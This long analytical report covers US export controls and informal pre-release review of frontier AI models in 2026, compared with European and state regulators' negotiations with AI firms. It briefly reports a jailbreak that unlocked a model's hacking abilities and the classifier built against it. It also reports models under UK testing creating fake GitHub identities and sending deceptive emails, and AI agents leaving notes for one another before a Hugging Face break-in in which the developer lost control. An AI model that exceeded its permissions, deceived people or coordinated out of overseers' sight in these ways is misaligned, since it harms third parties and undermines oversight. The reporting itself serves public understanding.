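Anthropic already blocked users in hostile countries. But it could not reliably check each user's nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately, so the company cut off everyone, including Americans. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, allows that a general shutdown may also have served a political purpose, presumably because it made American customers feel the order's effects.

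The Commerce Department did not put the directive through an interagency review. Jeffrey Kessler, the under-secretary who runs its export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), confirmed this at a House committee hearing in July and said that no review was necessary. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve an is-informed letter. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler also denied that Jassy's call had decided the matter. He told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

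### How serious the flaw was

Fox Business reported that administration officials believed Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic concluded from the evidence it saw that the technique had turned up a few minor, already-known vulnerabilities.

Anthropic later published a more detailed comparison in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which lists several less capable models that could identify the same vulnerabilities, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, even Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

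Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and thought the government's response was far out of proportion to the findings. In her view, the researchers had obtained the kind of help that defenders need from any AI model. About 100 cybersecurity professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They accepted that Mythos-class models were good at finding and weaponising flaws but argued that the models "are not uniquely good" at this.

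Anthropic's comparison is strong evidence about the results in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about what else someone might have extracted with the same technique, which seems to have been the officials' real worry. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it was judging its own product in the middle of a dispute. CAISI's opinion should carry more weight, because the centre belongs to the department that issued the order. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the dispute and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this account is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that officials had considered too weak to leave in use.

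### The negotiations

Anthropic's technical staff met officials virtually every day after the order. By Sunday 14 June some had travelled to Washington, and on Monday they met Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, at the Commerce Department. Sacks wrote on X that weekend that the problem should be easy to resolve and that "the ball is in Anthropic's court". By Tuesday the talks had ended without agreement.

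Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Herrera and Nolan note that many specialists in AI security think this is impossible at present, because every current model can be jailbroken in some way. On 18 June Politico reported a more achievable plan, under which officials and Anthropic would develop a method for judging when a jailbreak posed a serious danger.

On 26 June, Lutnick relaxed the order for Mythos 5 but kept Fable 5 restricted. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex and to the foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic. NPR's *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic’s most advanced AI model* describes the annex as a small list of American companies.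 Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the controls if circumstances changed.

So the model with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if officials cared mostly about who was using the models. They could vet a short list of organisations, but Fable 5 was for the general public, so they had to rely on its safeguards.

The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. The law firm Spencer Fane observes that the department's final letter set no criteria for reimposing the controls and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal if the department did so.

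### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick's letter of 26 June records one promise, that Anthropic would work with the government "on protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. He did not elaborate. Anthropic set out four commitments in its post of 30 June:

- Early access: when a model materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, Anthropic will give designated government partners expanded access to the model and its safeguards before broad release. The partners can run their own tests, and Anthropic will assign technical staff to work with them.
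- Information about safeguards: Anthropic will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the government, and share the new safeguards it builds in response so that others can test them. It will also send officials its threat intelligence reports before publication and take part in the vulnerability clearinghouse that the June executive order set up.
- Joint research: it will create teams to work on priorities it shares with the government, provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research, and offer its expertise in safety and in attacking its own models.
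- A common standard: it will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation, and contribute tests and tools.

Anthropic also worked with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier stops that technique in over 99% of cases, but this figure does not measure how well Fable 5 resists other jailbreaks. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming, which made the model worse for some legitimate users.

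The commitments to the government are much less precise than that test result. Anthropic did not say how early the access would be, how much computing power it would provide, or who would decide that a model had materially advanced the frontier. It is also unclear how much the government gained from the order, because Anthropic described the list as a mixture of existing work and new proposals and had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years. The full terms may go further than the public list, as Spencer Fane notes that the specifics remain undisclosed.

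Alongside these promises, Anthropic announced it was drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can discover it. Even with such a scale, the two sides would have had to agree on what Amazon's technique could do. By Anthropic's account, weaker models could do the same things, so the technique would have scored low on the first criterion. Officials who thought it opened up much more would have scored it higher.

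### What followed from refusing

At 1 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic had the legal right to keep its models online, but by 5:21 p.m. it had lost most of that right. The right gave the company little protection because officials could turn a disputed request into an order within an afternoon, without approval from outside the Commerce Department.

Refusing may still have been a reasonable choice at the time, because the order had the same effect as the withdrawal officials wanted. Under the compliance condition, the loss from agreeing was almost as large as the loss from refusing, so on that basis alone Anthropic should have agreed only if it was nearly certain that officials would act, but the Commerce Department had never used this power against an AI model. On the other hand, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which made an open fight with the government unusually damaging,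 and a withdrawal it announced itself might have been shorter.

Other developers now have clearer warning. Kessler told the House committee that if a developer ignores the route in the June executive order, his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict its models, and that the industry now knows this. The route is voluntary on paper, but Kessler was openly describing formal powers to back it up. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. A person familiar with the dispute called the result "a de-facto licensing regime", meaning that companies would not release such models without official approval, even though no law required it. When Lutnick was asked in September whether he trusted Amodei, he replied, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side" (Axios, *Lutnick*, 2026).

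This one dispute does not establish that officials will punish every refusal. They were already angry with Anthropic over the Glasswing list, and the company was in court with the Pentagon over a separate dispute. A developer with better relations might have received a longer deadline or a more sympathetic hearing. Agreeing might not have protected Anthropic, which had cut off SK Telecom as soon as officials asked and still faced export controls days later.

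The effect on safety is just as uncertain. Anthropic knew of no harm from the jailbreak when the order arrived. The eighteen days of restrictions may have prevented attacks without anyone knowing, but they also took the models away from people who were using them to find and repair flaws.

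## OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 and the unpublished federal review

Anthropic's models were still under export controls when the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had already been previewing the model to officials for about a month, including at meetings between Altman and the White House in early June. A source told Axios that this cooperation began before Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so fear of the same treatment can't have prompted it.

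### The request

On Wednesday 24 June Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick, who had signed the order against Anthropic twelve days earlier. According to Axios' source, Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. ONCD and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to start with a small set of government-approved partners while the administration built a system for testing new models. Neither office could have forced OpenAI to do this, but Lutnick's department could have tried, with the same kind of letter it had sent to Anthropic. Axios does not report that officials threatened to send one, and they had little need to after the order against Anthropic.

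The source said the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and denied that the administration was becoming more heavy-handed in general. OpenAI's results partly support the comparison. On ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, the largest version of GPT-5.6 was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much output. But OpenAI judged that the model fell short of the "critical" level in its safety policy. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack on its own.

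These two assessments are compatible because officials compared the model with Mythos, while OpenAI compared it with a threshold it had written itself. Neither comparison settles whether a model as good at hacking as Mythos should be held back, or for how long.

OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release, Axios reported, but had not expected the government to approve each customer or the first group to be as small as 20. Altman began a public post about the change with "Bad news" and wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. So after a month of previews in which officials learned a good deal about the model, OpenAI still knew little about what they would ask for.

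OpenAI was now in much the same position as the hypothetical developer whose rival has just been punished for refusing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, considers it certain that OpenAI noticed what had happened to Anthropic. OpenAI said publicly that a limited preview was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". That explanation is compatible with fear of an export order, because the risk of an order under the alternative would make a limited preview the stronger option.

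Waiting also hurt OpenAI less than it would have in an ordinary month, because its closest rival's best public model, Fable 5, was offline until 1 July. OpenAI then competed with it for only eight days before GPT-5.6 became generally available.

### Thirteen days of limited access

The preview began on Friday 26 June. The chosen companies could use GPT-5.6 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, or connect their own software to the model.

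Accounts of how these companies were chosen differ in emphasis. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report by The Information summarised in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). OpenAI's announcement mentions only that the company had shared the participants' names with the government. The company's description, reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), was that OpenAI sent names and the government gave feedback. Feedback could mean anything from a comment to a veto, and a comment would have the same result as a veto if OpenAI dropped every company that officials disliked.

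OpenAI complied but objected. Altman told staff in a memo that the company had made clear to the government that this was "not our preferred long term model". In public, OpenAI complained that the process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". By mentioning defenders, OpenAI answered the government's own argument, because a company that can't use the model to find flaws in its own systems stays exposed to attackers who have other tools.

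In the same announcement, however, OpenAI gave its own reason for going slowly. It wrote that no test can cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and it cited this uncertainty to explain both the stronger safeguards and the phased release. Given Altman's post, the company probably would not have chosen so small a preview unprompted, but it may have agreed with part of what officials wanted.

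CAISI carried out further tests during the preview. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions. It also planned two more weeks of testing in which people would try to get around the safeguards. Late on 7 July, the company announced that it would release all three versions to the public on 9 July. The limited preview lasted 13 days, close to the "couple of weeks" Altman had hoped for in the memo.

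Anthropic had disputed the request it received, and the resulting controls lasted 18 days. Judged by duration alone, agreeing saved OpenAI less than a week. But OpenAI's existing customers kept the access they already had, about 20 companies could use the new model throughout, and nobody threatened the company with criminal penalties. The comparison is rough, since officials had older grievances against Anthropic and were responding to a specific jailbreak in its case.

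The effect of the 13 days on safety is less clear. Axios' reports on the tests mention no flaw that CAISI found or that OpenAI fixed as a result. The testers may have found nothing serious, in which case the delay provided some reassurance, or they may have found something that both sides had good reason not to disclose.

### Whether the government approved the release

On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch. In the same Axios article, *Scoop*, a White House official denied that the administration had approved or cleared anything, saying "No such permission is required or granted". The official added that decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies" and that any tests or meetings with government experts were voluntary.

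The denial was legally correct. No statute required OpenAI to get a permit, and releasing the model to everyone on 26 June would not have broken any licensing rule. Axios' source was describing what happened in practice. Officials had asked for a limit, OpenAI kept to it while they ran their tests, and the company announced the general release once they had finished. Dropping a request does not grant legal permission, but a company that has been waiting for officials to do so will understandably call it a green light.

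The official's claim that OpenAI decided the scope of the release is less convincing. OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request, and Altman said it had planned something else. The company decided the scope only in the sense that it could have refused the request.

Both sides had reasons to choose their words carefully. An official who admitted to approving releases would have to name the law that allowed it, and might share the blame if a criminal later used the model in an attack. A company that has kept its customers waiting would prefer that they blame the government for the delay.

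Critics on the left and right agree with Axios' source. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that the steps add up to a licensing system, though no single step created one. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published the day the preview began, argues that the supposedly voluntary programme had been involuntary preapproval from the start and that the Anthropic and OpenAI cases had confirmed this. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was turning existing legal powers into "a backdoor licensing regime".

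The events of June and July fit the definition of de facto licensing, but they are a small sample. The White House's description would be much more credible if a developer released a model of this kind over officials' objections and faced no consequences. Anthropic came closest to trying this when it left Fable 5 online on 12 June, and received an export order the same afternoon.

### The executive order of 2 June

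OpenAI blamed the awkwardness of the episode on timing. The president had ordered a standing procedure for reviewing new models, but officials had not yet designed it. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave them 60 days.

The order puts three departments in charge of the design: the Treasury, Homeland Security, and the Department of War (formerly Defense), which acts through the National Security Agency (NSA). The Commerce Department is among the advisers, although it houses CAISI, which tested GPT-5.6. An earlier draft left the commerce secretary out of the consultation, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR Group.

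Officials set the level on the classified hacking test at which a model becomes covered. The NSA director decides whether a model has reached that level, after consulting the national cyber director and others. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may not learn exactly how its model reached it.

The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under terms that protect trade secrets and guard against leaks. The developer and the government also jointly choose "trusted partners" who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

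The order's 30-day period comes before the developer's planned release to other trusted partners, although news reports often describe it as coming before public release. The order does not limit how long those partners may have the model before the public does, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days after the government first gets access. GPT-5.6 went through roughly this sequence before the framework existed, with about a month of previews for officials followed by 13 days of access for selected companies.

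The length of the government's access was a compromise. A rejected May draft allowed up to 90 days, BGR Group reports, and some people in the industry had pushed for 14.

The order sets no standard that a model must meet during the 30 days. It doesn't require officials to give an answer at the end, or specify what they should do if they find something alarming. An official who wanted a longer delay would have to ask the developer for one, much as ONCD asked OpenAI in June. The order gives officials a regular way to learn about a model before release, but they still have to negotiate over the release itself.

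In July, the White House official cited the order's clause against mandatory licensing, which also covers any "preclearance, or permitting requirement", as evidence that OpenAI had needed no permission. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement through this order anyway, because doing so would have required an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress.

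The clause applies only to powers that anyone might claim under the order's section on frontier models, and a later section preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws. The Center for American Progress calls the Anthropic directive, issued ten days after the order, a stark contradiction of the clause. On the text alone this is doubtful, since Lutnick relied on export-control law, not the order. But for a developer deciding whether to refuse a request, it makes little difference which law officials would use to take the model offline.

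A developer could not rely on the clause in court either. The order's final provisions, as is usual in executive orders, state that the order creates no right enforceable against the government. A company that thought officials were running a licensing system would have to sue under some other law.

### The August framework

The administration finished the framework on time. A White House official confirmed on Monday 3 August that it was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft.

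The next day the White House presented it to leading AI companies, including Meta, Nvidia and the three that had seen the draft. Those present agreed to the arrangement. Outsiders know about it mainly from people familiar with the briefing. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account.

The framework reportedly covers models that are closed (the developer keeps the trained parameters private), state of the art, and a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had just called for a framework with "defined criteria" in a blog post that SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) quotes. A classified hacking test could supply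 a precise threshold, but developers would need to know that threshold to plan around it.

The June order does not mention the limit to closed models. Nolan notes that the limit excludes the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight releases from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Those companies would probably not submit a model to the American government voluntarily, so including them might have changed little. The limit matters more for American open-weight developers. Some were unsure whether they could submit a model and worried that customers would prefer products the government had reviewed.

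Developers may give the government a covered model for up to 30 days. (SiliconANGLE reports that companies provide access at least 30 days before public release, but the order's text and Nolan's sources both give 30 days as the maximum.) Officials from several agencies carry out the review, with no single agency in charge. They told companies to submit models as close to ready for launch as possible.

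Developers keep changing a model and its safeguards until late in the process, so results from an early version might not apply to the product that customers get. Testing a nearly finished model reduces this problem, but some risks arise earlier. OpenAI's security researchers traced that summer's break-in at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to early May, when AI agents were evaluating an unreleased model and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. A review that starts 30 days before launch could easily come too late to catch something like this.

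One reported provision does address use inside the company. A model under government review stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, taking part would do more than delay a release. AI developers use their newest models to write code and do research, so thirty days without one could slow work on the next.

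The framework is voluntary in the same sense as the request to OpenAI, and Kessler's warning to the House committee applies to developers who ignore the framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration seemed to be heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach.

### The decision not to publish

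The administration chose to keep the framework private. The June order requires the hacking test to be classified, and Constantin reports that the thresholds are classified too, but the framework itself is not. Officials could therefore have published the procedure while keeping the test secret. Revealing exactly which hacking tasks the government tests might help a hostile developer or tell attackers what to look for, but that concern doesn't obviously apply to the length of the review or which officials conduct it.

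Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable rules for advanced AI, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies have read it. Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right called for the framework to be published in early September.

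None of this had an immediate effect. The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, CBS News reported. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders still didn't know, including which models it covered and who had been allowed to read it. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent critics.)

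Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders also can't tell whether officials have changed it since August. A published rule usually leaves a record of its amendments. Officials could revise this framework in a meeting with the companies concerned, and a developer that was not invited might keep preparing for the old terms.

### The request to keep models from British testers

Conner also left open whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The White House's ONCD had already asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report on 24 September. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

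One reason was to secure American systems first. A senior administration official gave Politico another, simpler reason: the developers were American companies. The official added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

Anthropic appears to have complied. It had already released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI, and had announced that the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations". It said it was working with the US government to expand access to more partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. It did not publicly attribute the decision to a request, and it declined to comment to Politico.

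OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. However, the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release in early September, a British government spokesperson told ITPro (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, has sections on the institute's tests of how the model behaves and how well people can monitor it.

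Those tests are hard to reconcile with a policy covering every new frontier model, unless the US government had finished its own tests of GPT-6 Astra first. That is possible, because the request concerned the order of testing, not a permanent ban. UK AISI had also tested Fable 5 before its launch in June and received Mythos Preview in April. Either American officials tested first each time, or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

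The order of testing matters because CAISI is a small centre, while Bloomberg describes UK AISI as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. If British testers have to wait for American ones, a backlog in Washington could leave them little or no time to test a model before its launch.

Nolan reports that in July UK AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations by models it was testing, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6. These included creating fake identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards, so the results don't show how the public versions behave. The episode shows what another set of testers can find, but an American official could also cite it as a reason to be careful about who tests new models and how.

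The British institute could do little about the request, since it has no legal right to test the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes a post by Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, who wrote that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and called for mandatory independent testing. If Britain made testing compulsory, an American developer might have to break British law to satisfy a request from Washington, or keep its model out of Britain.

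### Releases since September

GPT-6 Astra was an obvious candidate for the new framework because it is a closed model and OpenAI made strong claims about its abilities. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the company described it as better than Anthropic's most advanced models and as meaningfully approximating artificial general intelligence. The rollout began on 3 September, 30 days after the White House meeting. Either officials or OpenAI might have proposed phasing it, since the company had cited both officials' wishes and its own reasons for phasing the release of GPT-5.6.

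In its Mythos 5.1 announcement, Anthropic connected wider access to the model with its US government talks. This is the clearest sign after August that officials were still influencing who could use a new model.

Later that month, OpenAI pulled a new release after widespread security worries, and GPT-6.1 looked likely to be late (Hale, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, 29 September 2026). Such a delay does not by itself show that officials asked for it, because OpenAI had its own good reasons to be cautious after the Hugging Face break-in.

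The November releases looked more ordinary. On 9 November Anthropic made Fable 5.2 available to all users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the less restricted Mythos version through the company's verification programmes. In June, by contrast, Lutnick had attached a list of permitted organisations to a government letter. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

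Officials may have been involved in a launch even if it drew no attention. The June order does not require anyone to announce that a model is covered, that a review has begun or how it ended, and developers submit their models under nondisclosure terms. A review also might not cause a visible delay. Seventy-five days passed between the start of GPT-6 Astra's rollout and the publication of the GPT-6.2 report, which is enough for 30 days of government access and several weeks with trusted partners. If a developer builds that time into its schedule, customers will not see a postponed launch. Customers learned about the limit on GPT-5.6 because officials asked for it only days before the release and OpenAI complained in public.

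## AI products changed after talks with regulators that hold published powers

The White House offices that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 had no law on model releases to back their request. European privacy authorities and American state attorneys general also negotiate with AI companies in private, but in those cases both sides know in advance which law applies if the talks fail.

### Google's Bard in Ireland

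Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises them for the whole European Union. It enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets it order a company to stop using personal data and fine it up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. A company planning a high-risk use of personal data must first write an impact assessment that sets out the risks and how it will reduce them.

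In May 2023 Google told the commission that it would launch its chatbot Bard in the EU in June. Graham Doyle, a deputy commissioner, said publicly that month that his office had not seen an impact assessment or received a detailed briefing, Silicon Republic reported. The commission sent Google a detailed list of questions, and Google paused the launch. The two sides also met, but CPO Magazine notes that little about the meeting became public and that the assessment Google reportedly handed over was not published.

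Bard arrived in the EU about a month late, in July. According to The Irish Times (2023), Google had added clearer notices about how it used and stored data and let users refuse reviews of their conversations. It also agreed to review Bard after three months and report to the commission. Because Google owed that report to the commission rather than the public, outsiders can't easily check whether the changes lasted.

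After the talks, Google had improved what Bard's users saw but had not established that it had built PaLM 2, the underlying model, lawfully. In September 2024, the Data Protection Commission (2024) announced a formal inquiry into whether Google should have written an impact assessment before developing PaLM 2. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2023) had asked Google in June 2023 for any assessments of Bard or PaLM 2, although Bard was already available in Britain. The ICO made the request in a letter that it later disclosed with parts removed.

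### Meta's training on European posts

In March 2024 Meta told the Irish commission that it planned to train its language model on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. The privacy group Noyb objected that the posts could include personal information. Meta intended to start using the posts on 26 June. It postponed the plan indefinitely after a meeting with the commission on 13 June, according to the Hamburg data protection authority's press release, *AI training with personal data on Instagram and Facebook* (2024).

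Public accounts gave different impressions of who had decided on the pause. *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024), published the next day by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, welcomed "the decision by Meta to pause", which on its own could have suggested that Meta had volunteered. In Britain, the ICO's *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024) said that Meta had responded to the ICO's request. Silicon Republic reported that Meta called the outcome a step backwards for European innovation. The Irish commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) later said that Meta had agreed to the commission's request.

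The commission then asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, for a formal opinion on how the law applies to AI training, a step that American officials did not take in June 2026. The board published general criteria in December 2024, and Meta revised its plan. The pause had lasted about eleven months when Meta was due to start training on 27 May 2025.

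The commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists several changes Meta made. The company gave users more notice, made the objection form easier to use and available inside its apps, and added measures to remove identifying details and filter the training data. But it did not have to ask users for permission. Meta relied on the "legitimate interests" provision of the GDPR, which lets a company use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. The training data therefore still included data from users who did not object. A German consumer group asked a court in Cologne to stop the training, and the court refused four days before the planned start.

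The commission expected Meta's report on its safeguards in October 2025. In its annual report of June 2026, the commission wrote that Meta's report was due only after the company had completed a training run with European data. The commission also wrote that it "has not approved or found compliant" Meta's use of the data. The White House later similarly denied that it had approved GPT-5.6, but the commission, unlike the White House, has a statute under which it could still rule against the company.

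Such talks are routine in Ireland, where the commission recorded 498 supervisory engagements with the multinational technology sector in 2025. In March that year, LinkedIn told the commission that it planned to start training models on members' data in November. After the commission objected, LinkedIn used less data from a shorter period, improved its protection for users under 18 and filtered out some sensitive material. OpenAI showed the commission the inner workings of ChatGPT Agent, which performs tasks such as booking restaurants, and then gave users clearer warnings before the European launch.

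The commission has a practical reason to prefer talks, which can be faster than formal action. It fined LinkedIn €310 million in October 2024 over targeted advertising, and LinkedIn appealed. By the end of 2025, after more than a year, the court had heard only preliminary questions and had not ruled on them. LinkedIn changed its AI plan in about eight months. However, a formal order lets the company challenge the regulator before a judge. In November 2025, TikTok got a court to suspend an order over its data transfers to China until its appeal could be heard.

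### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy's privacy authority, the Garante, negotiated with OpenAI only after ordering it, at the end of March 2023, to stop processing Italians' personal data through ChatGPT. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not shown a legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, had told people too little about this collection, and had no way of keeping young children off the service. OpenAI blocked access from Italy, and its executives met the authority by video a few days later.

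On 11 April the Garante published a list of changes it required from OpenAI before it would lift the order. ChatGPT returned before the end of the month. DW's *Google's AI model faces probe over data use in EU* mentions new warnings and an option to keep conversations out of training. OpenAI also asked Italian users to confirm their age.

The Italian restriction lasted about as long as Bard's delay in Ireland, so talks without an order were no faster in this case. The talks were less disruptive because Google's European customers did not lose a service they already used. But the Italian authority's demands were public while OpenAI was still deciding whether to comply. The Garante kept investigating after ChatGPT returned and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. OpenAI challenged the fine in court.

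### OpenAI's restructuring

A nonprofit had controlled OpenAI's business from the start, but in late 2024 the company proposed to end that control. According to Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, the original plan would have made the nonprofit a separate philanthropic body with no explicit connection to AI safety.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could challenge this. OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit, and under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's stated mission is to benefit everyone, so Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, in effect represented all of humanity. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in his state.

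Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened her review of OpenAI's recapitalization in October 2024. By January 2025, California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office had asked OpenAI in writing how it would move assets out of the nonprofit (The Markup, 2025). Later that year, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general.

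The California and Delaware attorneys general also used the review to raise safety concerns. In September 2025, after a private meeting with OpenAI's lawyers in Delaware, they issued a public letter about the dangers of ChatGPT for children and teenagers, according to the Associated Press' *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety* (2025). Bonta also spoke directly to Altman and said afterwards that he was "encouraged", according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

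On 28 October 2025 both officials announced they would not object to the revised plan. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta described the terms as concessions secured through extensive negotiations. His office published the signed agreement, a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), so readers can see how firm each safety term is.

| Safety term | How firm it is |
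|---|---|
| The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | OpenAI must give notice before materially changing this power, but the agreement never requires the committee to use it |
| The committee has an effective right to approve the business's safety decisions | A contract between the nonprofit and the business provides for this, and California receives a copy |
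| The business's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety questions | The business's certificate of incorporation requires it |
| The nonprofit appoints the business's directors and can remove them | This holds while the nonprofit keeps a special class of shares, and its board may decide to give them up |
| OpenAI will keep reducing risks to teenagers | The agreement sets no measure or deadline |

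Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. These terms make it much firmer than the promises Anthropic published after the Fable 5 dispute. Delaware's announcement lists similar commitments as conditions of Jennings's decision but doesn't name a court for disputes.

A judge could fairly easily decide whether OpenAI had abolished the safety committee or failed to give California notice, but would find it much harder to decide whether the committee should have stopped a particular model, because the agreement gives no test for that. The company's articles also do not define "safety and security decisions", according to a commentary in Fortune (2026).

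OpenAI has met at least one deadline, which gave it a year to appoint a second director who sat only on the nonprofit's board. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September 2026. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, objects that the other nine members of the nonprofit's board still serve on both the nonprofit's board and the company's. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a critic who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never visibly imposed its values on the business.

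The safety committee's remit covers model development, including the experiments that led to the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. But according to California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. If so, the committee couldn't have stepped in to halt the attack before then.

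Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Delaware also served a subpoena, Baker reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026). On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI under California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

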